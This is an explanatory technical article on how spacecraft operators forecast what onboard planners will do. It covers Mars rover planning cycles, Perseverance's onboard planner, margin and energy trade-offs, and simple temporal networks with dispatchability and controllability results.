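# Predicting what an autonomous spacecraft will do: ground copies of onboard planners and limits on their choices

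## How a spacecraft's day is planned from the ground

Spacecraft operators send commands to a spacecraft and check what it did from the telemetry it radios back. Traditionally, they write out both the actions and their times in advance, so they can forecast the spacecraft's day by reading the commands and allowing for some error. An onboard planner is software on the spacecraft that decides which activities run and when. It makes forecasting harder because it keeps revising the timeline after the last command has left Earth. Operators still need a good forecast because they use it to budget power, data and observing time.

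Mars rovers show the problem most fully. A radio signal from Earth takes minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover live, and images from orbit do not show the rocks and sand ahead of it well enough to plan every move. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates Curiosity, which landed in August 2012, and Perseverance, which landed in February 2021. Perseverance began daily use of the Mars 2020 Onboard Planner (OBP) in October 2023. The daily routine for using it developed from Curiosity's.

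### One planning cycle

A rover's working day is a sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours 40 minutes. Its work is divided into activities, such as a drive or a set of images, each with a predicted duration, energy use and data volume. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016), a JPL case study of three Curiosity campaigns, describes planning on three timescales. Strategic planning looks weeks or months ahead. Supratactical planning lays out about a week and supplies a skeleton plan for each sol, with the main objective, the communication windows and allowances of time, energy and data. Tactical planning is the daily work of turning the latest telemetry into the next command load. *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers*, which covers the older rovers Spirit and Opportunity, explains that the ground team cannot plan some activities until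 it knows how the previous ones came out, because the terrain and the results of drives are uncertain.

The cycle begins when telemetry arrives. Curiosity sends most of its data through Mars orbiters, in three to five relay passes a sol, and the planners use the data that has reached Earth by the start of their shift. They call the last pass whose data arrives in time the decisional pass. On "restricted" sols, the rover's end-of-day data arrives too late, and the team has to plan further ahead. A downlink team reads the telemetry to check the rover's health and the outcome of the previous plan, while an uplink team prepares the new commands. At an early meeting, the engineers report the rover's condition and any constraints on the day, and the scientists preview what they want to do.

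Scientists and engineers then draft their parts separately. The scientists pick targets from images the rover took at its last stop. The rover planners, who program the driving and the arm, work out the route. A team member merges the pieces with the skeleton plan, and everyone checks whether the result fits the predicted time, energy and data. If not, they shrink or drop activities. One of the ten operators interviewed for *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021) described telling a colleague that "something has to go" when a plan drew too much power. Perseverance's team does this work in COCPIT, a web-based tool. According to NASA's *COCPIT Mars Perseverance Rover*, it continuously checks the plan against its constraints and models power and data.

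Once the team has approved the plan, it writes the sequences, the lists of commands that carry it out. Engineers simulate the sequences and check them against the flight rules, the mission's standing restrictions on what anyone may command. When Perseverance landed, it had about 800 flight rules, of which software checked about 60, according to Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) in *Mission Systems Engineering*. People checked most of the others by hand. After a last approval meeting, the team sends the commands by direct radio link in the rover's morning. The rover then carries them out without contact with Earth, except during its relay passes.

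This process took 16 hours over two shifts when Curiosity landed, and 9.5 hours by the later campaigns in the JPL case study. By March 2025, planning one sol for Perseverance took less than six hours on average, according to Hazelrig and colleagues.

### What the planners have to forecast

Several kinds of resource limit a plan. Time passes whether or not the rover uses it. Activities draw down the rover's stored energy, and its generator refills it. Peak power is the most that all the running equipment may draw at one moment, and an activity frees its share as soon as it ends. The rover's storage and the capacity of the relay passes limit data volume. Some equipment, such as the arm, serves one activity at a time. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025), a talk by one of OBP's developers, adds sequence engines, which are limited because the flight software can run only so many sequences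 at once.

Planners forecast a rover's energy as its battery's state of charge, the stored energy as a percentage of capacity. Curiosity's generator, which turns the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity, gave about 110 watts at the start of the mission and gives less as it ages. A rover of this type uses more power than that just by being awake, so it runs its batteries down while it works and recharges them while it sleeps. Planners care most about the charge at handover, the moment next morning when the following plan takes control, because that plan starts with whatever charge is left. They set one minimum for the charge at handover and another for its lowest point during the sol. Gaines quotes a report from Curiosity's sol 1170, when the predicted charge was below both minimums, so the team dropped an activity of the rover's mineral analyser and cut back the weather station's observations.

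Planners have to predict how much data each relay pass will carry, which depends on the orbiter and on how high it rises in the rover's sky. Pictures needed for the next day's decisions must be ready before the decisional pass and fit within the predicted capacity of the passes up to and including it. If the prediction is too high, the planners may start their shift without the image they planned to use to choose a target.

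Motors and some electronics must be warm before the rover can safely use them. In Curiosity's plan for sol 780, heaters warmed the camera mast during the morning's engineering chores, ready for the science block that followed. (ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at rocks, needed cooling instead, for the sake of its data.) As Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, heating takes more time and energy when the part starts out colder, so the amount needed depends on the time of day. The forecasts therefore depend on one another. If a drive overruns into the evening, the photographs after it are taken in colder air, the heating takes longer, and the battery has less charge at handover.

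The planners also need to know the rover's position. The arm can reach only what is in front of the rover, and a rover planner can't draw a safe route across ground that the cameras haven't seen. On sol 548 Perseverance started a 200-metre drive and stopped after 20 metres because its wheels were slipping more than the planners had allowed. It had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip, according to Verma, Maimone and colleagues in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*. Even a successful drive can end somewhere the planners did not pick. They give every drive a cutoff time so that it doesn't run into the activities and relay passes that follow, and when the rover steers itself, it normally drives until then and stops wherever it is.

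### Master and submaster sequences

In the traditional command structure, a single master sequence runs the whole sol. It wakes the rover's computer and shuts it down, and it starts each block of work at a fixed time. Each block has its own submaster sequence, which runs the individual observations or drive commands. Curiosity's master sequence for sol 780 was in control from 10:00 until 10:00 the next morning, so an observation at 02:45 on sol 781 was part of the plan for sol 780.

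Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, a talk on Perseverance's ground software, give a specimen of a master sequence:

| Time | Command |
|---|---|
| 11:42:03 | Wake the computer |
| 11:50:42 | Manage heating |
| 11:54:30 | Start the remote-science submaster |
| 13:05:38 | Clean up after remote science |
| 13:12:34 | Start the drive submaster |
| 15:10:21 | Clean up after the drive |
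| 15:19:50 | Start the post-drive imaging submaster |
| 15:53:54 | Clean up after imaging |
| 15:59:12 | Shut down the computer |

People on Earth set all of these times in advance. The time between a block's start and its cleanup is the block's expected duration plus some margin in case it takes longer than predicted. At cleanup, the master stops whatever is still running and returns the instruments to a known state. Curiosity's master waits for the cleanup time even when the block finishes early.

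The waiting is wasteful, but it makes the day easy to forecast. In the example, post-drive imaging starts at 15:19:50 whether the drive took one hour or nearly two. Operators can look up the light and likely temperature for that minute, and know when the computer will go to sleep. Chan and colleagues, writing before Perseverance switched to its onboard planner, reported that under normal conditions execution deviates only minimally from the plan.

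### What an onboard planner may change

An onboard planner works from conditions instead of the clock times in a master sequence. Connell and colleagues compare their master sequence with a planner's version of the same afternoon. In the planner's version, remote science may run at any time between 11:30 and 13:30, should take 53 minutes, and needs a warm mast and camera. The drive has to come after remote science, needs warm wheel motors, and must not overlap a relay pass. Imaging has to come after the drive. Software on the rover calculates start times from these conditions and the rover's temperatures and battery charge, and recalculates them when an activity fails or ends well off schedule.

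The onboard planner still uses the operators' predictions. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024), an overview by the system's developers, lists the predicted energy, duration and data volume that the ground sends with each activity. If operators predict that a drive will take two hours, the planner reserves two hours for it and receives the actual duration only when the drive ends.

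On Perseverance, the planner may change when activities start, and may reorder them where the conditions allow. It schedules when heaters come on and when the computer sleeps and wakes. It can abort an activity that goes on too long, and it can run or skip activities that the operators have marked as optional.

An onboard planner normally can't control what happens inside an activity. Gaines explains that OBP carries out activities by starting sequences that people on Earth have written and checked, just as a master sequence does. It doesn't control the communication windows either, and its requests to put the rover to sleep go through the same checks as sleep commands from the ground. Some spacecraft software does choose the content of an activity. For example, AEGIS, which runs on both rovers, picks targets for an instrument to examine.

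These limits narrow the forecasting problem considerably. Operators know what each activity consists of, though they may not know when or in what order it will run or, if it is optional, whether it will run at all. Hazelrig and colleagues add that the team does not write plans that could branch into quite different sols, so it will not find that the rover drilled a rock instead of driving. Even so, Connell and colleagues warn that the content and timing of the onboard schedule "can vary greatly" from the schedule on the ground.

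### Deterministic and predictable

A program is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same output. It is predictable if its operators can forecast the output closely enough to plan by, even without knowing all the inputs. The difference matters for an onboard planner, which can be deterministic but still hard to predict if operators know too little about its inputs.

Suppose a rover's planner takes an optional set of photographs, which uses 4 percent of the battery, only if at least 60 percent will remain afterwards. The operators expect the battery to be at 65 percent at that hour, give or take 2. If the planner reads 64 percent, it takes the photographs, and if it reads 63, it skips them. The operators therefore can't be sure they will get the photographs, even though the planner always makes the same choice from the same reading. The uncertainty also affects later activities,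 because a rover that skips the photographs may sleep sooner and recharge, and an activity that the forecast had ruled out may then go ahead. With the same planner and an expected charge of 75 percent, give or take 2, the operators could promise the photographs to the scientists.

A program can also be nondeterministic without making forecasts less useful. For example, it could toss a coin to decide which of two similar images to take first. The order would not matter if both images used the same resources and neither needed particular lighting.

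OBP resembles the planner with the photographs. According to Reich and Chien, it places activities one at a time without going back to undo an earlier placement, and people on the ground can know the order in which it will consider them. Engineers can also rerun the scheduling code on Earth from the starting conditions the rover recorded and trace how it reached its schedule. They don't have that record before the sol, and the schedule is sensitive to how long activities take, whether they succeed, hardware temperature, and the remaining energy and time. In flight, the planner has run about 16 scheduling cycles a sol on average, each from updated values.

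For the forecast, Connell and colleagues' ground simulation has to substitute predicted charge and temperatures. The arithmetic also differs. Hazelrig and colleagues admitted that, as of March 2025, the mission was using three different power models that nobody had reconciled.

Hazelrig and colleagues call OBP a "non-deterministic system" although its algorithm is repeatable, probably because a repeatable system looks much like a non-deterministic one to an operator who does not have the inputs. The team first considered simulating a range of possible sols before approving a plan. It settled for simulating the most likely one, reasoning that the constraints in a typical plan generally leave few other ways for the sol to go. This is the judgement of people who built and run the system, and it holds best for the sols they describe, on which most cameras work in daylight and operators don't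 schedule blind drives at midnight.

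## What a fixed timeline costs

Operators who write a master sequence avoid most of this uncertainty because they choose every start time. But when an activity ends early, the rover stays awake and idle until the next start time, which drains its battery.

Durations are hard to predict. A camera sets its own exposure and focus and compresses its pictures, which takes longer for some scenes than for others, and a drive takes longer on bad ground. Failures can waste more time than early finishes, since a drive that stops after ten minutes leaves nearly its whole slot empty. *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017), an early account of the software that became OBP, explains that Curiosity often lost the unused time in both cases.

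Cautious planning can also make a measurement worse. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on Perseverance's arm, has a minimum working temperature and an ideal one. In the talk *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025), one of OBP's developers, explains that planners using master sequences assumed cold conditions and allowed long heating times. As a result, SHERLOC often operated above its ideal temperature.

### The Curiosity productivity study

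Gaines and colleagues measured the waste in their case study of Curiosity, using data from 2014 and 2015, when all Mars rovers still ran on master sequences. The three campaigns covered 67 sols. Curiosity spent 19 of them surveying an outcrop called Pahrump Hills, 24 driving uphill along a route called Artist's Drive, and 24 at Marias Pass, where two rock formations meet. For each sol, the researchers compared the planned durations and energy use with the rover's telemetry. They also interviewed 13 members of the operations team.

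These are their averages per sol, for plans of different lengths:

| Length of plan | Computer on, predicted | Computer on, actual | Energy, predicted | Energy, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sol | 635 min | 611 min | 2,438 Wh | 2,216 Wh |
| Two sols | 557 min | 537 min | 2,267 Wh | 2,094 Wh |
| Three sols | 541 min | 519 min | 2,164 Wh | 1,988 Wh |

The predictions were about 4 percent too high for computer time and 8 to 10 percent too high for energy. The gap in computer time is probably small because the master sequence kept the computer on until the planned shutdown, even if the rover had finished its work. How the rover spent that time matters more. At Pahrump Hills the plans contained little idle time, but the telemetry showed much more.

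Gaines and colleagues judged the predicted durations at Pahrump Hills "fairly good" and blamed them for only a small part of the idle time. Most of it came from the margin and cleanup time that planners had added. Activities rarely ran into their margin and even more rarely past it, so the rover usually spent both periods awake with nothing to do. Parjan and Gaines, in *In OBP We Trust*, a later paper on testing OBP, cite the same study for a much larger error, an average under-run of 28 percent. They may be counting margin as part of the prediction.

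Heating predictions were much worse. At Pahrump Hills the plans allowed 11 hours for warming up equipment, and the rover needed 4. Tables of heating times were laborious to produce, so engineers made only a few, such as one for winter and one for summer. They based each table on the coldest conditions in its period.

The researchers then estimated how much more Curiosity could have done. They counted the time when its computer was on but idle, or running only a neutron detector that can work alongside other activities, and the electricity the rover discarded because its batteries were full. By their rule of thumb, 200 watt-hours of discarded energy or two idle hours could support one hour of driving or remote sensing. They estimated 72 spare hours at Pahrump Hills, 62 on Artist's Drive and 70 at Marias Pass, or between 2.6 and 3.8 hours a sol. At Pahrump Hills they also checked that there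 was enough unused daylight for the extra work.

Fixed timing explains only part of that spare capacity. After a drive, Curiosity had to wait for people on Earth to see its new surroundings and choose targets, and flexible start times would not remove that wait. The researchers thought this dependence on the ground was perhaps the largest factor. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017) report in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, a shorter version of the study, that 41 percent of the mission's sols were restricted. The team also had too little time to fill long plans with work.

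The study didn't cover a winter or a drilling campaign. The researchers were also looking for ways to improve rover software, and two of them, Gaines and Rabideau, went on to build OBP. They had some reason to look for spare capacity, but the comparison of plans with telemetry doesn't depend on their opinion.

### Separate and shared margin

A hypothetical example shows how much of the margin comes from fixing each start time. Suppose a rover has to do five activities in a row. Their durations are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 45 minutes and a standard deviation of 8 minutes.

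A planner who fixes the start times has to give each activity its own slot. Suppose the planner makes each slot long enough for 95 cases out of 100. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so each slot is

45 + 1.645 × 8 ≈ 58.2 minutes.

Five slots take about 291 minutes, of which 66 are margin.

A planner who lets each activity start when the previous one ends has to cover only their total. The average total is 5 × 45 = 225 minutes. For independent durations the variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is 8 × √5, or about 17.9 minutes. The 95th percentile of the total is then

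225 + 1.645 × 17.9 ≈ 254 minutes.

Sharing the margin saves about 36 minutes because the five activities rarely all run long on the same day. Time left over from a quick activity can go to a slow one, which can't happen when each has its own slot.

Each of the five activities has a 5 percent chance of overrunning its slot, so the chance that the rover has to cut off at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the planner would need slots of almost 64 minutes each, or 318 minutes in all.

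The saving shrinks when the durations are correlated, as they would be if a cold morning lengthened every warm-up. If every pair of activities has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 5 × 8² × (1 + 4ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile of the total rises to 276 minutes, and sharing saves only 15 minutes. With a correlation of 1, all five activities run long or short together, so the planner needs 291 minutes with or without sharing.

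Shared margin doesn't correct predictions that are always wrong in the same direction. Curiosity's heating tables overestimated most warm-up times, so their total would also have been too long. To recover that time, the rover has to use the temperatures it measures on the day.

Fixed events also limit how much activities can share margin. Suppose the rover can't work during a relay pass that comes after the second activity. The planner then needs separate margins for the first two activities and the last three. The total reserve rises to about 266 minutes, and the saving falls from 36 minutes to 24.

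### What happens to the forecast

To share margin, the rover must let each activity start when the previous one ends. Every start time after the first then depends on how long the earlier activities took. If the five activities in the example begin at 10:00, the two plans give these start times:

| Activity | Fixed start | Expected start with shared margin | Range covering 95 percent of days |
|---|---|---|---|
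| 1 | 10:00 | 10:00 | none |
| 2 | 10:58 | 10:45 | ± 16 min |
| 3 | 11:56 | 11:30 | ± 22 min |
| 4 | 12:54 | 12:15 | ± 27 min |
| 5 | 13:53 | 13:00 | ± 31 min |

With shared margin, the fifth activity will probably start almost an hour earlier, but the operators can predict its start time only to a window about an hour wide. If the durations have a correlation of 0.5, the saving shrinks and the window widens to ± 50 minutes.

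An hour's uncertainty in timing matters to a scientist who wants a low sun to cast shadows across a rock. It also makes the timing of the rover's heating and sleep uncertain, so operators can no longer calculate the battery's charge at handover from a single timetable and have to consider a range of possible schedules.

Some of those days may lack an activity. Chien gives the example of a drive that follows a set of images and must start by a certain time. With a master sequence, the rover stops the imaging at its cleanup time, which protects the drive. With OBP, imaging that runs long can delay the drive, and if the deadline passes, the rover can't start it. Operators can prevent this by giving the imaging a cutoff time, but the cutoff brings back part of the fixed timeline and some risk of losing images.

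Chien warns that flexible scheduling can lead to "highly variable outcomes". OBP revises its schedule at least hourly while the rover is awake, and each revision may change the rest of the sol. With a fixed timeline, the uncertainty is mostly about whether each activity will finish in its slot.

### When saved energy is useful

Whether to accept the looser forecast depends partly on how short of energy the rover is. None of the three campaigns fell in winter, and Curiosity was discarding surplus electricity during them. Finishing early therefore mostly gave it a chance to use more daylight.

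The same idle hour does more harm to the mission as a rover's plutonium generator weakens. At its original 110 watts, Curiosity's generator made about 2,700 watt-hours a sol, enough for both the 2,438 watt-hours predicted for the average one-sol plan and the 2,216 that the rover used. If the output fell to 90 watts, or about 2,220 watt-hours a sol, the rover could still just do the work, leaving aside losses in charging. But the forecast would be nearly 220 watt-hours over the supply, and the planners would have to drop about an hour of driving or remote sensing.

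Idle time also uses real energy. By the rule of thumb that Gaines and colleagues used, a rover uses about 100 watt-hours for each hour it sits idle with its computer on, so the 66 minutes of unused margin on an average day in the invented example would use about 110 watt-hours. A rover that slept instead would save most of that energy for the next sol, when a weak generator might not be able to replace it.

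Energy saved by finishing activities early is useful only if the battery has room for it. Once Curiosity's batteries have charged, the rover sends surplus electricity to a shunt, a circuit that discards it. If the batteries would have filled by 04:00 anyway, and early finishes during the day fill them by 02:30, the rover discards electricity for an extra hour and a half and reaches handover with the same charge. (A full battery does help the forecast, because it wipes out any error that has built up in the predicted charge.) Chien notes that on Perseverance, too, energy saved on one sol often carries over to the next but may not, because battery capacity is limited. The surest way to benefit is to use the energy on the same sol.

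The first release of OBP let Perseverance sleep sooner when it finished early and begin later sols with more charge. Parjan and Gaines describe a second release, then planned for spring 2024, that would let the rover use the saved time and energy for optional activities during the same sol. Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting with sol 1319, in which optional activities added about 7.7 percent to the work operators had ordered directly.

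He considers another benefit more valuable. When a plan finishes with more charge than predicted, the team can avoid a "recharge" sol, spent refilling the battery, and finish a long investigation sooner. He doesn't say how many such sols the mission has avoided.

By 25 September 2025, OBP had run 384 plans covering 656 sols. According to Chien, no fault had forced the mission back to master sequences, though it did use them around solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact. These results, reported by the developers themselves, show that Perseverance can work without a fixed timeline for long periods, but the 7.7 percent does not measure how much more it did than it would have with one. Measuring that would require comparing these sols with similar sols under master sequences, allowing for the season, the terrain and the kind of work.

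## Plans that leave start times open

Activities can share margin without a full planner on board. Operators can send the spacecraft a flexible temporal plan, which sets the activities and their order but gives a range for each start time. An onboard program called the executive picks each start time during the day. In a master sequence the start times are already fixed, whereas an onboard planner like OBP can also change the order of activities.

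Operators who use a flexible plan don't know when the drive will start, but they can calculate the earliest and latest times it could start. They can rely on those limits only if the executive's choices always satisfy the plan's constraints. This is hard to ensure, especially when an activity's duration depends on the terrain.

### Events and the time between them

Planners can write such a plan as a simple temporal network, a format that the computer scientists Rina Dechter, Itay Meiri and Judea Pearl published in 1991. It consists of events, such as the start or end of an activity, and constraints on the time between two events. If event X happens at time T(X) and event Y at time T(Y), a constraint gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u:

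l ≤ T(Y) − T(X) ≤ u

Suppose a rover has to take photographs and then drive before a relay pass at 13:00. Its plan has these constraints:

- The photographs start at 10:00 or later.
- The drive starts 50 to 90 minutes after the photographs start.
- The drive ends 60 to 100 minutes after it starts.
- The drive ends by 13:00.

A planner can draw each upper bound on the time between two events as an arrow from one to the other, with the bound as its length. The drive's upper bound of 100 minutes becomes an arrow of length 100 from the drive's start to its end. Its lower bound of 60 minutes means that the start time minus the end time is at most −60, so the planner draws an arrow of length −60 from the end back to the start. To include clock times, the planner adds an event for the moment 10:00 and measures them from it.

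A network is consistent if at least one set of times satisfies all its constraints. This is the case if and only if the network has no loop of arrows whose lengths add up to less than zero (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2025, *Recent algorithmic advances in simple temporal networks with uncertainty*). The total around a loop is an upper bound on the time between an event and itself, which is always zero, so no timetable can satisfy a loop with a negative total. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can check for such loops in time proportional to the number of events multiplied by the number of constraints.

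In the rover's plan, the longest loop goes from 10:00 to the end of the drive (180), back to its start (−60), back to the start of the photographs (−50) and back to 10:00 (0). The total is 70, so the plan has 70 minutes to spare. If the relay pass moved to 11:40, the first arrow would drop to 100 and the total to −10, so the plan would be 10 minutes too long.

Shortest paths also give the window in which each event can happen. The length of the shortest path from 10:00 to an event gives the latest time it can happen, and the length of the shortest path back, with its sign reversed, gives the earliest.

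| Event | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs start | 10:00 | 11:10 |
| Drive starts | 10:50 | 12:00 |
| Drive ends | 11:50 | 13:00 |

Every time in a window belongs to some valid timetable, but the executive can't choose a time from each window independently. If the photographs start at 10:00, the drive has to start by 11:30, although its window ran until 12:00. If they start at 11:10, the drive has to start at exactly 12:00. After each event, the executive therefore has to work out new windows for the remaining events, a step called propagation.

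### What the executive has to recalculate

Propagation takes processor time, and the executive has to do it while starting and stopping activities promptly. Muscettola, Morris and Tsamardinos (1998), in *Reformulating Temporal Plans For Efficient Execution*, addressed this problem for Remote Agent, the software that later controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for a short experiment.

They began with the obvious procedure. The executive picks any event whose window includes the present moment and whose required predecessors have happened, sets that event's time to now, updates all the other windows and repeats. Each update can involve the whole network. The procedure can also go wrong, as they showed with two tasks, one lasting 1 minute and the other 2. The tasks must end together, and each must start within 10 minutes of the plan's start.

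The shorter task can start between minutes 1 and 10, and the longer one between minutes 0 and 9. Together, the constraints require the longer task to start exactly 1 minute before the shorter one, but no single constraint requires this. At minute 5 both windows are open, so the executive may start the shorter task. The next update then shows that the longer task should have started at minute 4. The executive could catch the problem by moving the windows of all waiting events up to the present and updating the network before every choice, but that would make it even slower.

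Muscettola and colleagues instead had software prepare the network before execution, so that when an event happens, the executive only has to update the time windows of the events directly linked to it. The executive considers an event only after everything that must precede it has happened. Among the windows of these eligible events, it finds the earliest opening time and the earliest closing time, waits until some moment between the two, and then executes an event whose window is open. A network is dispatchable if this procedure satisfies every constraint no matter which permitted moments the executive picks.

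They proved that software can turn any consistent network into an equivalent dispatchable one. It first calculates the shortest path between every pair of events and adds a direct link for each. The hidden one-minute rule in the example then becomes a link between the two start times, and updating only the neighbours has the same effect as updating the whole network.

A network with every possible link is large, so the software next removes redundant links. It can drop a link from A to C that sets a latest time for C if some event B lies on a shortest path from A to C and the link from B to C also sets a latest time (its length isn't negative). This is safe because the limit from B is always at least as tight as the one from A. A mirror-image rule removes redundant links that set earliest times. In the example, the link from the start of the longer task to the common end has length 2. It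 is redundant because the path through the start of the shorter task also has length 2 (1 + 1).

The result is a chain with three pairs of bounds, one fewer than the original network. The longer task starts 0 to 9 minutes after the plan begins, the shorter one starts exactly 1 minute later, and both end 1 minute after that.

Muscettola and colleagues applied the method to the three plans they expected Remote Agent to generate and execute in flight:

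| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 56 | 39 | 66 |
| Links in the original plan | 390 | 144 | 424 |
| Links between all pairs | 3,080 | 1,482 | 4,290 |
| Links after pruning | 156 | 102 | 192 |
| Most links at one event, original plan | 18 | 14 | 26 |
| Most links at one event, after pruning | 11 | 9 | 12 |

The last two rows matter most for the executive, because the largest number of links at any event limits how long an update can take. Pruning cut that limit by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

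Morris, one of the three, describes a gap in the proof in a later paper, *The Mathematics of Dispatchability, Revisited*. In some cases the pruning removes too much. Suppose A and B have to happen at the same moment, and both within 10 minutes of C. The links from C to A and from C to B each make the other redundant, so the 1998 procedure drops both, and the 10-minute limit is lost. Morris notes that a revised algorithm, also from 1998, avoids the error by treating events with a fixed separation as one.

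Morris also found a test for dispatchability that doesn't require tracing an executive's steps. Every pair of events joined by a path must have a shortest path that runs back in time along negative links, then forward along the rest. Such a path passes through an earlier event, whose time the executive already has when it handles the other two. In the example with two tasks, the original network connected the two start times only through the tasks' common end, which comes after both, so the executive couldn't enforce the one-minute rule in time.

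### Durations the executive can't choose

Dispatchability guarantees that the executive can meet every constraint if it chooses the time of every event. On a rover, the ground team often makes part of that choice.

Suppose a drive lasts between 30 and 60 minutes, depending on the terrain. The rover takes photographs after the drive and must first warm its camera mast, which takes 20 minutes. To avoid wasting heat, the operators require the warming to finish during the last 5 minutes of the drive.

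The network is consistent. For example, a 45-minute drive with the heater on from minute 22 to minute 42 satisfies every constraint. But the executive can't control how long the drive lasts, and no strategy for starting the heater satisfies the constraints for every possible drive length. If the drive lasts 30 minutes, the heater has to start between minutes 5 and 10, and if it lasts 60, between minutes 35 and 40. At minute 10 the rover is still driving, and the executive can't determine how long the drive will last. If it has started the heater by then, any drive longer than 35 minutes violates the constraints, and if it hasn't, a 30-minute drive does.

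The test for negative loops misses this because it treats the drive's duration as something the executive can choose. A simple temporal network with uncertainty distinguishes durations the executive can't choose from those it can. The executive decides when an activity with an uncertain duration starts, but learns when it ends only once it has ended. The plan is dynamically controllable if some strategy, using only what has already happened, satisfies every constraint for all values of the uncertain durations within their stated bounds.

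Hunsberger and Posenato compare this property with two others. A network is weakly controllable if a valid timetable exists for every combination of durations, provided that the executive knows all the durations in advance. The heating plan is weakly controllable, but that doesn't help a rover, which can't know the durations in advance. A network is strongly controllable if one fixed timetable works for every combination. A master sequence with slots long enough for the slowest case is strongly controllable, which is why it needs so much margin.

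Operators can fix the heating plan in three ways, each with a drawback. They could let the heating finish up to 30 minutes before the drive ends and keep the mast warm until then. The heater would start at minute 10 whatever the terrain, but the rover might use half an hour's worth of energy holding the temperature. They could heat the mast after the drive, which always works but always adds 20 minutes. Or they could have the rover drive until a fixed cutoff, as rover planners do when the rover steers itself. The executive could then count back from the cutoff to decide when to start heating, unless a fault ended the drive early.

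Uncertain durations also narrow the possible windows. Hunsberger and Posenato give the example of a technician who has to do a repair at a client's house between 10:00 and noon. The trip takes 20 to 40 minutes and the repair 30 to 90. The technician has to start within 10 minutes of arriving and finish within 135 minutes of leaving the warehouse. If the technician could choose both durations, any departure between 9:10 and 11:10 would allow a valid timetable. But traffic and the fault determine them, so only departures between 9:30 and 9:50 are safe. For a 9:30 departure, their strategy is to start the repair 10 minutes after arriving if the trip takes less than 35 minutes, and 5 minutes after arriving otherwise. A forecaster who read the departure window off the ordinary network, which treats both durations as choices, would get two hours instead of 20 minutes.

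Earlier researchers had defined dynamic controllability, the most useful of the three kinds of controllability and the hardest to analyse. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) showed, to their surprise, that software can test for it efficiently. Their paper, *Dynamic Control of Plans with Temporal Uncertainty*, also shows how to execute a network that passes the test.

Executives for such networks commonly use conditional rules called waits. Suppose an instrument may begin warming up at most 10 minutes before a 30-to-60-minute drive ends, or at any time afterwards. Because the drive could last 60 minutes, the executive holds the warm-up until minute 50 or until the drive ends, whichever comes first. If the drive takes 35 minutes, the warm-up can begin at minute 35. The operators can't predict exactly when the wait will end, but they know that the warm-up won't begin before minute 30 and that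 the wait won't last past minute 50.

### Recent work on uncertain durations

Researchers took longer to extend dispatchability to these networks. They had defined such a network as dispatchable if every ordinary network produced by fixing its uncertain durations at possible values was dispatchable. According to Hunsberger and Posenato, only an informal argument supported the claim that an executive could then run the plan safely. More recent work, which they summarise, specified an executive and proved that a network is dispatchable in this sense if and only if every run of that executive satisfies all the constraints, whatever values the uncertain durations take.

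Other work has made the networks smaller. *Converting Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty into Minimal Equivalent Dispatchable Form* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds an equivalent network with the fewest links. For n events and k uncertain durations, its running time grows as kn³. Hunsberger and Posenato later published a faster version, but it was incomplete because they had assumed that one wait for each uncertain activity would be enough. The executive may need different waits for the same activity, depending on which later event each wait protects. *A Better Algorithm for Converting an STNU into Minimal Dispatchable Form* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2025) replaces that version with an algorithm whose running time grows as mn + n²k + n² log n, where m is the number of constraints. In their tests, it ran about ten times faster than the 2024 algorithm.

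Speed probably matters less for spacecraft than these papers suggest. Remote Agent's expected plans had at most 66 events, and software can convert a plan once, before execution begins. Operators might benefit more from another algorithm in Hunsberger and Posenato's journal article. Standard tests show only that a network isn't dynamically controllable. This algorithm also identifies a loop of constraints that causes the failure, without taking longer in the worst case. For the heating plan, the loop would involve the uncertain drive, the 20 minutes of warming and the 5-minute tolerance. Operators could then decide which to relax.

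These guarantees hold only if durations stay within the stated bounds. If the operators bound a drive at 30 to 60 minutes and it takes 70, the executive may break a constraint. Wide bounds are safer, but they make the plan harder to control. The networks also represent only time, so a plan can satisfy every timing constraint and still run the battery too low, because an early finish or a late start changes how much energy the heaters use.

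### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Muscettola and colleagues expected Remote Agent to control Deep Space 1 for six days in October 1998. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that Remote Agent instead ran in 1999, for two periods totalling about 48 hours. It planned engineering activities such as optical navigation, in which the probe photographs asteroids to work out its position.

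Remote Agent had a separate planner and executive, both on board. The planner produced a whole plan for a stretch of time and handed it to the executive. The plan consisted of parallel timelines, each describing one aspect of the spacecraft, such as what the engine was doing or where the spacecraft was pointing. Each timeline was a series of intervals with flexible start and end times, and constraints linked intervals on different timelines. For instance, an interval of engine thrust had to fall within an interval when the spacecraft was pointing in the right direction. The starts and ends of the intervals formed a simple temporal network, which the software converted into dispatchable form before the executive ran it.

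The windows were therefore precise, but operators could calculate them only once there was a plan. Remote Agent chose its own activities to meet goals sent from the ground, so anyone forecasting its behavior before it had planned also had to predict which activities it would choose.

### Windows for Webb's visits

The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, leaves much less to its onboard software. Planners at the Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore send it an ordered list of visits, each a set of exposures of one target. Each visit has an earliest start time, a latest start time and a latest end time. The software follows the list in order, starting each visit as soon as the previous one has ended and the new visit's window is open. It skips a visit if the latest start time has passed, and abandons one if the telescope can't lock on to the guide star it needs to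 hold its aim.

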